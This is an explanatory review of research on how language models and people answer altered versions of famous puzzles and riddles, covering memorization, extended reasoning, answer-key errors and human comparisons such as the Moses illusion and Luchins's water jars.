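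The simplest way to reverse the answer to the Monty Hall problem is to hide two cars and one donkey, as cpldcpu does. The contestant's first pick is then a car two times out of three. In those cases the host shows the other car and the remaining door hides the donkey, so the contestant should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models recommended switching, which is more likely to win the donkey.

However, the text of this variant doesn't say that the host knows what is behind the doors. If the host opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a car, staying and switching would be equally good. The intended answer depends on a rule that the reader has to supply from the famous version. To get the variant right, a model therefore has to use that rule without assuming that everything else in the original still applies.

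In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem that states what the host knows. One door hides a car and the other two hide sheep. One of the sheep is worth a fortune, and the contestant wants it instead of the car. The contestant can tell the two sheep apart, but the host can't. After the contestant picks a door, the host chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep and opens one, revealing the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

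There are three equally likely first picks:

- If the contestant picked the valuable sheep, the only other sheep is the ordinary one, so the host always shows it. This accounts for 1/3 of all games.
- If the contestant picked the car, the host shows either sheep with equal probability. The ordinary one appears in half of these games, or 1/6 of the total.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host has to show the valuable one, which didn't happen here.

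The probability that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and it is better not to switch.

Avena and colleagues report that several models answered "switch". This variant is harder than the original, so difficulty could again explain the errors, and only the kind of error can show that the models answered the familiar puzzle instead. The question offers three answers (switch, don't switch, no difference), so a model that picks a wrong answer at random would choose "switch" half the time. Without a count of how many models gave each wrong answer, the result illustrates substitution more than it measures it.

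The study also compared well-known probability paradoxes with disguised versions. Most models were almost perfect on the famous versions, except for Simpson's paradox, and average performance fell by more than 20% on the disguised ones. This agrees with the result for the grid puzzles, and the models were much newer, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. But the disguised set seems to include the sheep problem, which changes the correct answer as well as the setting, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the disguise. Some of the stronger models also recognized and named the source of a disguised problem, which would make the drop smaller than if the disguise had worked.

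### Newer models

Scores on trivial puzzles rose quickly over the period these studies cover. In the Unpuzzles test, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o got 19.6% of the trivial versions right, and the April 2025 release of o3 got 74.2%. Models from 2026 still differ considerably. On the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the question as written, while each of the other eight models treated more than a third of the riddles as if they contained a trick.

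A model's skill at ordinary puzzles is a poor guide to how it will do on trivial versions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 both solved 87.6% of the original puzzles in the Unpuzzles test, but o3 scored 14 points higher on the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the originals but was 11 points behind o3 on the trivial versions. This means recent results on ordinary puzzles can't show whether the problem has gone away. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles written by people, the best result of nine models. Those puzzles were in their original form, so a model could do well on them and still fail a trivial version, such as the one about 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons.

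## Do people make the same mistakes on altered riddles?

People also answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked, so a wrong answer to an altered riddle doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a human reader. To compare models with people, researchers have to give both the same riddles.

### Thirty pairs of riddles

Fascendini and colleagues tested this with 30 pairs, each containing a riddle from the internet and an altered version without the trick. One pair uses the riddle about the cowboy whose horse is called Friday, although in the test's version he arrives on Sunday and stays one night.

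Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, always in a separate request. The 100 people, whom the researchers recruited at Princeton University, answered three originals and three altered riddles each, on paper and with no time limit. These were the average scores:

| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| 100 people | 50.5 | 80.5 |

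The models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their replies to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Even if all of those human replies were wrong, they would make up about 60% of people's errors, compared with 90.8% for the models.

People had more trouble with the originals, where 57.6% of their errors came from taking the question at face value. Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick (2018) explain why in *Learning psychology from riddles*. In one of their riddles, a truck with its headlights off drives towards a cow lying in the road. There is no moon and the street lights are off, but the driver sees the cow easily. It is daytime, but only 34% of people in one sample and 39% in another worked this out. Mentioning the missing lights makes readers picture the night. When the researchers asked people to imagine a car speeding with its headlights off, 68% pictured a night scene, compared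 with 9% for a parked car. The 30 riddles in the Princeton test include a similar one about a black dog.

Someone who has heard a riddle before can remember the answer instead of having to get past the first reading. Few of the Princeton participants seem to have been able to do this. The researchers excluded answers to riddles that a participant already knew, and this removed only 8 of 600. A person who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday has no remembered answer to give. The study therefore compares models that know many of these riddles with people who mostly don't, and it can't show how often people fall back on a riddle they remember.

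### How well did the models know the riddles?

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers adapted a check from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that tested base-nine addition). The check tests whether a model can complete a text from its beginning. Given the first 60% of each problem in a public mathematics test, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It couldn't complete any problem exactly on a newer test, so its exact completions on the older one probably weren't just guesses based on how such problems usually end.

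Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words to continue. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left little to complete besides a stock ending such as "How is that possible?". They counted a continuation as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of the longest word sequence it shared with the original.

| Model | Riddles continued nearly verbatim (%) | Originals correct (%) | Altered correct (%) |
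|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the originals. This alone is weak evidence of recall, because a stronger model may be better at both. The more useful analysis compared individual riddles, adjusting for riddle difficulty and model ability. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. That would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%.

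Having memorized a riddle helps a model with the original and hurts it with the altered version, which general weakness at riddles can't easily explain. The effect is modest, but the memorization check probably misses much of what the models have learned, because a model can learn that the horse is called Friday without memorizing the riddle's exact words. Qwen3.5 continued only one riddle nearly verbatim, though it closely paraphrased many others and solved 73.5% of the originals.

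Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that knowing a riddle well doesn't have to lead to substitution. It reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 51 points higher on the altered versions. It also did better than the human average on both kinds of riddle, so the contrast between people and models in this study doesn't apply to every model. The other eight models averaged about 46% on the altered riddles.

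### The Moses illusion

A fairer human comparison needs people who know the default version. Since 1981, psychologists have studied this by asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, although many know that the Ark was Noah's. In the original experiments by Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson, people gave the default answer to 52.3% of questions like this one.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, used 40 such questions and gave each participant half of them in distorted form. The four options were the default answer, another wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". Participants were told that some questions might have no answer and that they should choose "can't say" for those. In the first experiment, 98 students got 76% of the normal questions right but only 39% of the distorted ones. This default-variant gap of 36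 points is about the same as the models' average of 34 on the riddles, although the two tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

The students chose the default answer to 49% of the distorted questions and the other wrong answer to only 3%. Excluding "don't know" responses, the default answer made up about 94% of their errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between the two wrong options.

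People make these errors even when they know the correct name. In a second experiment, 200 online participants gave the default answer 52.6% of the time, and this rate barely changed when the researchers left out questions for which a participant couldn't supply the correct name afterwards. Money also made little difference. Across two further experiments, participants who could win or lose 30 cents on each question gave the default answer 39% of the time, compared with 45% for those with nothing at stake. The participants with money at stake skipped more questions but didn't get reliably more right.

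People might notice the wrong name and answer the question they think was meant, as a model may have done with the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some people to take each question literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people usually noticed the mistake, ignoring it should have been an extra step. But the people told to ignore mistakes found the task easier.

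Speckmann and Unkelbach favour the explanation that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember, and answer once the match is good enough. Moses resembles Noah closely enough to pass, but the illusion disappears when the name is Nixon instead. Similarly, models did better on the trivial puzzles once a disguise had removed the resemblance to the famous text.

### Luchins's water jars

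The Moses illusion depends on knowledge that people acquired long before the experiment. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a few minutes of practice can have a similar effect. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

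$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

People first solved several problems that required filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. They were then asked to measure 18 units with jars that held 15, 39 and 3. The long method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but they could also fill the first and third jars, since 15 + 3 = 18. In *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's groups used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two problems of this kind.

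Their answers were correct, so this isn't substitution in the strict sense. Using the long method may not have been a poor choice either. Shulman points out that someone who has practised it needs only a few seconds to use it and might take longer to look for a shortcut.

A problem that the long method can't solve is a better test. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems before a test that included a problem of this kind. Of the students who had no practice, 95% solved it, compared with 43% (6 of 14) of those who had 40 practice problems. The groups were small, but accuracy fell significantly as practice increased.

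Crooks and McNeil assigned the amount of practice at random, so they could show that practice caused the failures. Researchers who test commercial models can't do this, because they don't control how often a riddle appeared in training. They can only measure how well a model has memorized the riddle, as in the text-completion check.

Warnings have had mixed results. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote in 1950 that most attempts to prevent the habit were quite ineffective, according to an abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. Telling models to read carefully and avoid memorized solutions also helped only a little in the test by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

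### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker says or understands on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to altered tasks. They suggest that people may do worse under unfamiliar conditions when time is short, but have the competence to adapt if they get enough time to think and revise. They don't test this hypothesis on people.

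Many people who answer "two" in the Moses illusion can name Noah when asked directly, so their error comes from failing to use what they know rather than from lacking the knowledge. The same could be true of a model that fails an altered riddle, and a score alone can't rule it out.

The riddle study gave people much better conditions for showing their competence than it gave the models. People had as long as they liked, while the models ran without extended reasoning and had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The 50.7% therefore measures how models do when they have little room to work out an answer. The study didn't test whether they do better with a long chain of reasoning.

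Wu and colleagues accept that their tests may have given models too little room to work out an answer. They reply that worked examples in the prompt can count as extra room, and that with 16 examples, GPT-4 still did worse at addition in base nine than in base ten. This is a fair reply for addition, but seeing worked examples isn't the same as having time to check an answer.

### Is it rational to expect a trick?

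Almost every question that looks like a riddle has a trick answer, so it could be reasonable for a model to give one. Fascendini and colleagues reply to this objection that their conclusion holds whether the behaviour is called pattern matching or rational inference from form, because either way the models don't check whether the content requires a trick.

The reply is convincing for the cowboy. A riddle's form helps a reader guess how it will end, but a reader who has reached the word "Monday" no longer has to guess. The old answer makes sense only if "Monday" is probably a misprint, and nothing in the sentence suggests that it is. The objection is stronger for altered riddles that still sound odd, because the reader has some reason to think the writer made a mistake. The question "How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, even when nothing does. But people who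 read the same words seldom looked for a trick.

A related objection is that the result is trivial because a model will do best on whatever it has seen most often. Wu and colleagues answer that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it under new conditions, as physicists do when they use mathematics to predict what would happen in a universe unlike ours. This standard is reasonable for a model, but the students with the water jars didn't always meet it.

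Human rigidity may be rational. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that people stick to one way of seeing a task because tracking details and switching to another view take mental effort. This could explain why people kept using the long method with the water jars when it still worked. It is a less convincing explanation of the Moses illusion, where paying people to be careful made little difference.

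### How reliable are the human scores?

Comparisons with people also depend on how researchers measure the human score. In 2024 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported that people answered 90% of questions about short English statements correctly and outperformed language models. One item says that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and asks whether Mary was kissed. The intended answer is no, but a reader might reasonably assume that Cleo or Alice kissed her back.

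In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to 120 new participants. Those who could see the statement and the question together got 85.2% right. Those who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared got 73.0%. An earlier version of the study, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), reported a score of 81% for GPT-4, so people outscored it only when they could reread the statement. The newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 got everything right.

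Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading tests comprehension better, because people usually hear language only once. For altered riddles, the version with rereading seems fairer, since a model also has the whole text available while it answers. The Princeton participants had the riddles in front of them too. People who only heard a riddle might miss the changed word more often, so the Princeton participants' 80.5% may overestimate how well people do in conversation.

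The original 90% also included very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, and Rakshit and colleagues use this to explain why their own figure was nearly five points lower. But these checks made up only 5% of the questions, so removing them would lower the score by only about half a point, even if everyone got them right. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as a different group of participants.

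Marking had a larger effect. Rakshit and colleagues asked new judges to review 840 longer model replies. In 191 cases (22.7%), at least 80% of the judges accepted a reply that the original study had marked wrong. The opposite happened in 54 cases (6.4%). The original marking therefore made the models look worse than they were.

Fascendini and colleagues had a similar problem because some of their riddles have more than one valid answer. The cowboy who arrives and leaves on Sunday could have ridden in just after midnight, slept and left in the morning, so his horse need not be called Sunday. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle but decided to count such alternatives as correct. With only one accepted answer, people would have scored 36.7% on the original riddles instead of 50.5%, and 77.4% on the altered versions instead of 80.5%. People did better on the altered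 riddles under both rules, while models did better on the originals. The exact human scores are less certain because all the participants came from one university's pool, and human accuracy on the scrambled alphabets varied considerably between groups.

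## Do reasoning models miss the change, or notice it and override it?

The riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues left open whether extended reasoning would have helped the models. More steps should help a model that skipped over a word, because it can reread the text as it works. But a model can also use the extra steps to reinterpret a condition that it read correctly the first time.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that reasoning models often fail by noticing the change and overriding it. One of their altered puzzles includes the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. A reasoning model took the statement for a typo and reasoned as if the puzzle were the Tower of Hanoi.

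### How ReasoningTrap is built

The puzzle comes from ReasoningTrap, a test with 84 altered competition problems and 80 altered puzzles. The competition problems come from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each original. The researchers used o4-mini to discard versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original. After a person with mathematical training checked the rest, 84 of the 1,100 versions remained.

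In one original problem, Zou and Chou run six races, and the winner of each race is more likely to win the next. Zou wins the first race, and the task is to find the probability that Zou wins exactly five of the six. GPT-4o-mini's altered version has only one race, which Zou has already won, so the probability that Zou wins one race out of one is 1.

The puzzles are trivial versions of famous ones. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the attendant can just point to an empty one. In the famous version, every room in an infinite hotel is taken, so each guest has to move along by one to make space for a new arrival. The 80 puzzles use only ten such ideas, so they aren't 80 independent tests.

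### Two measures of overriding

Ordinary accuracy can't separate a model that missed the changed condition from one that read it and then ignored it. Jang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each reply's reasoning and judge whether the model had registered the condition. They then calculated accuracy on only the replies that passed. They call the result p-pass@1:

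$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k c_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies, $p_k$ is 1 if reply $k$ registered the change and 0 if it didn't, and $c_k$ is 1 if its answer was right. Suppose 80 of 100 replies register the change and 48 of those 80 are right. The model's p-pass@1 is 60%. If four of the other 20 replies are also right, its ordinary accuracy is 52%.

The second measure follows the reasoning as it develops. A program turns each paragraph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. It does the same for the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

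$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the paragraphs and cos measures how similar two lists are. If four paragraphs out of ten are closer to the old solution, the ratio is 40%.

Contamination made little difference to p-pass@1 up to about that level, but beyond it the score fell sharply. A paragraph that mentions the old solution only to reject it probably also counts as close to that solution, which may be why a moderate ratio did little harm. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. This fits a model that starts with the problem it was given and drifts towards the familiar one.

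### Ordinary and reasoning models side by side

Jang and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same family, or the same model with extended reasoning off and on. They asked all of them to reason step by step, so the ordinary models wrote out steps too, only fewer. These are some of the p-pass@1 scores, in per cent, with the published margins of error:

| Ordinary / reasoning | AIME, ordinary | AIME, reasoning | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning |
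|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59.1 ± 7.8 | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 40.9 ± 4.0 | 39.1 ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 45.1 ± 7.0 | 33.3 ± 6.6 | 74.3 ± 3.3 | 38.3 ± 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 46.2 ± 7.4 | 24.1 ± 5.3 | 74.2 ± 3.4 | 38.5 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7 ± 7.9 | 49.1 ± 8.2 | 66.2 ± 3.8 | 51.7 ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off / on | 58.6 ± 7.2 | 50.5 ± 7.5 | 70.1 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 4.3 |
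| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off / on | 57.8 ± 7.9 | 57.0 ± 8.0 | 80.0 ± 3.9 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |

The reasoning model scored lower in every pair, though some of the differences are well within the margins of error. Qwen2.5-32B beat QwQ-32B by 9.9 points on the AIME problems, and the margins of 7.8 and 6.8 on their scores combine to a margin of about 10 on the difference. But Qwen3's drop of about 36 points on the puzzles is far too large to be chance.

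GPT-4o-mini's judging of the replies probably made the reasoning models look worse. It was told to look for steps similar to those of the correct solution, which isn't quite the same as checking whether a reply noticed the changed condition. An ordinary model's whole reply may fit within the 15 paragraphs shown to the judge, so the judge may have failed replies that ended up wrong. Excluding those replies raises the model's p-pass@1. A reasoning model's long chain could pass because of a good opening, then lower its p-pass@1 by going wrong later.

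The results are more mixed for ordinary accuracy, which doesn't depend on this judgement. QwQ-32B was only 3 points behind Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME problems and 8 points ahead on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 66% of the puzzles right with or without extended reasoning. But extended reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 73.3% to 52.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 67.7% to 37.2%.

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a model that noticed the change and overrode it. With extended reasoning on, it registered the changed condition in 96.3% of its replies to the puzzles, according to the judge, yet nearly two-thirds of its replies were wrong. Even if the judge was lenient, the model can't have missed the change in most of the wrong replies.

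### Errors in the answer keys

The competition problems are weaker evidence than the puzzles because some of their answer keys are wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of these problems as samples, and three have faulty keys. One asks for all real numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

given that $x \neq 1$. The key says 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.

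In another problem, the task is to find the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, using the digits 1 to 9 once each, with $a$ to $f$ taking six consecutive values. The answer key gives 1/36, but $(2 \times 3 \times 5 - 1 \times 4 \times 6)/(7 \times 8 \times 9) = 6/504 = 1/84$ is smaller. In the third, the task is to find the least value of a sum, but none exists because one number can be anything above 1.

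A program marked these problems by matching answers exactly, so a model that answered 1/84 would have got no credit. Reasoning models may have lost more marks this way, because they are more likely to check their work. The six samples can't show how common such errors are in the whole set, but errors in three of them make small score differences on the competition problems hard to interpret.

### Three ways the reasoning goes wrong

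Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failed reasoning. In *interpretation overload*, the model generates several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them. In *input distrust*, it treats the question as if it contained a typo, mistranslation or other error. In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent.

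The first two involve overriding something the model has read, while the third is closer to missing it. One of their examples adapts the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and so do its offspring. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the Fibonacci numbers.

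Training for long reasoning also makes models express more doubt in general. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from seven families and found that the reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty more often and corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of replies, against 3–15% for the others. The test used ordinary questions, where checking one's own work is usually useful. On an altered problem, the same habit can lead a model to doubt the question instead of its first approach.

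Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, give an example of a model supposing, partway through its reasoning, that the problem "has a typo and meant that B and D are distinct". They looked for such moments by tracking sudden shifts in the model's internal state. Of 151 shifts they examined by hand, 27% came with hesitation, repeated self-correction or similar signs of trouble. The others were routine, such as the start of a calculation.

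### Does less reasoning help?

If long reasoning leads models back to the familiar problem, cutting it short might help. Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. A short limit suits many of the altered problems because they need little work. However, someone using the model can't know in advance which kind of problem they have.

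The length of the reasoning can't fully explain why models fail on altered problems. Lee and colleagues tested three smaller models on problems from ReasoningTrap, stopping the reasoning when a model's internal state shifted sharply and it was confident about its next word. On the altered competition problems, this lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 33.1% for one model, lowered it slightly for another and left the third unchanged. Letting the models continue, with an added remark that their reasoning was changing direction or going in circles, raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. More reasoning also helped OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems, where its accuracy was 26.5% at low effort and 38.5% at high effort.

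In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that extended reasoning had almost no effect on altered problems. Their test, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. One original problem asks when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

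DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.5% of the originals and 22.7% of the altered problems. Extended reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered problems. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points on the originals and lost 2 on the altered problems. The gap between the two sets is large partly because the researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve. That choice can't explain why extended reasoning helped so little on the altered problems, where there was far more room to improve.

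In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning more finely. They wrote trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. In the famous version, the problem is to find how many people it takes to reach that chance, and the answer is 23.

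The researchers asked the same models to use different amounts of reasoning, from none up to thousands of tokens where the model allowed it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned more. They often began by writing that the problem resembled the birthday paradox or another famous problem, then tried to apply that problem's solution.

OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers inserted more irrelevant mathematical puzzles into the question. The added puzzles made the famous paradox less recognizable, though distractions should also make a question harder. Disguising trivial puzzles led to similar gains. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so such tests can't detect this problem.

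Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five replies to each question and compared the shorter replies with the longer ones. Accuracy again fell with length for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, but this is weaker evidence because a model may reason longer when it is already having difficulty, so the length could be a result of the error. This was much less of a problem when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

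### Extended reasoning on and off in 2026

Newer models seem to gain a little from extended reasoning on questions with an obvious but wrong answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 of these. In one, the choice is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be driven there. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

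Tang also reports that Claude gained 20 points on questions where a stereotype or usual story suggests the wrong answer, and lost 20 on questions where the trick lies in how far a word or phrase applies. But each category has only five questions, so 20 points is one question. The overall gain of about 3 points is three questions out of 100, which is also too few to be sure the gain is real.

*HalluWorld* (2026), which tests whether a model's statements match a world the researchers specified, found a pattern closer to noticing and overriding. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on facts it had been given, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on what those facts would lead to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that careful rereading settles questions about the given facts, while questions about their consequences give a model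 more opportunity to make up plausible intermediate events.

Extended reasoning helps more clearly when the variant requires calculation. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compared direct reasoning with reasoning that includes backtracking and self-checking. Backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions but raised it on arithmetic with changed rules, where the models backtracked too little by default. On letter-level tasks, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning made almost no difference for one model and sometimes lowered accuracy for another.

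The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that extended reasoning helps the strongest models slightly on average but hurts them on some kinds of question. It shows no general drop as large as Qwen3's on the puzzles in 2025. However, none of these four tests uses altered versions of famous puzzles, where models are most likely to fall back on a remembered solution. Extended reasoning could still hurt current models on those.

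Comparisons of this kind also tend to understate the effect of reasoning, whether it helps or hurts. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that when extended reasoning is switched off, models often reason in the visible answer instead, so a score with reasoning "off" may come from a model that still worked through several steps.

### Is the model sensibly correcting a slip?

A model that overrides a condition may be making a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. People often mistype, and many more people ask about a famous puzzle than about any one altered version of it. If 10 of every 11 people who type the altered wording meant the classic puzzle, the classic is the better guess.

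The odds that someone wants the classic problem despite the altered wording depend on how easily they could write that wording by accident. Suppose $n$ people want the classic for each person who wants the variant, and a share $\epsilon$ of those who want the classic make exactly this slip. The odds in favour of the classic are then $n\epsilon$ to 1. If $n$ is 1,000 and one person in 100 makes the slip, the odds are 10 to 1 for the classic. If only one in 10,000 makes it, they are 10 to 1 for the variant.

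The defence is plausible for the car problem, because someone could easily confuse "towards" with "away from", and asking when the cars will meet implies that they do. It doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody who wanted the usual solution would write "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, so $\epsilon$ is close to zero and the classic puzzle is a bad guess at what was meant, however famous it is. The same goes for "permanently infertile".

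Even when the classic is the better guess, a careful answerer would say that the cars never meet as the question is written, but would meet after about 2.3 hours if they were driving towards each other. This answer is useful to all 11 people, whereas silently correcting the question gives one of them a wrong answer and no way of knowing why. One reply about the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" was better in this respect, because it at least stated its interpretation of the phrase.

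Tests that mark only the final answer give the same zero to a model that states its assumption and to one that never noticed the change. Markers could record separately whether a reply says which question it is answering. Users can catch an error much more easily when the reply states the assumption behind it.

It is also unclear whether reasoning generally makes models read more charitably. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examined how models interpret "some". Listeners usually take "some students passed" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. Extended reasoning pushed models towards the literal reading, the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly helped them infer what the speaker meant. The effect of training varied by model. Training on examples of long reasoning lowered the share of "not all" readings from 75.6% to 39.7% in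 one family, but training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised it from 41.0% to 85.9% in a small model.

### What happens when the prompt rules out a slip?

A warning can test the defence directly. Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. If the models had only been correcting supposed slips, this should have removed most of the gap. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

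| Model | Original | Original, with warning | Altered | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3 | 72.4 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0 | 79.2 | 25.1 | 29.2 |

The warning raised accuracy on the altered problems by about 5 points on average across all the models, but they still scored about 47 points lower than on the original problems without the warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about twice as much from the warning with extended reasoning off as with it on.

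The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems by 37 points. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when a problem asked whether a game was fair, a model might question the definition of fairness and refuse to give a definite answer. Ordinary questions also need some charitable reading, which gives the defence some support.

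Yan and colleagues then included the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. This made a slip by the user even less plausible, because someone who has just shown the model the answer for cars driving towards each other has little reason to ask the same question again. With both the example and the warning, accuracy on the altered problems rose to 49.4% for o1 and to only 29.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The idea that the models were correcting a user's slip is therefore a poor explanation for most of these errors.

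The 32 problems with no solution were particularly hard, and DeepSeek-R1 handled 3.1% of them correctly. Adding both the warning and an example of another unsolvable problem raised this to only 11.3%, but raised GPT-4.5's score from 13.1% to 58.1%. Some models may treat every question as solvable, which is a broader habit than recalling one famous solution.

Jang and colleagues tried three hints, each telling Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it should follow the instructions. The best hint raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, close to the 43.4% it got with extended reasoning off. On the altered MATH500 problems, the best hint recovered 10 of the 16 points that the model lost with extended reasoning on. None of the hints changed its accuracy on the original problems by more than 3 points.

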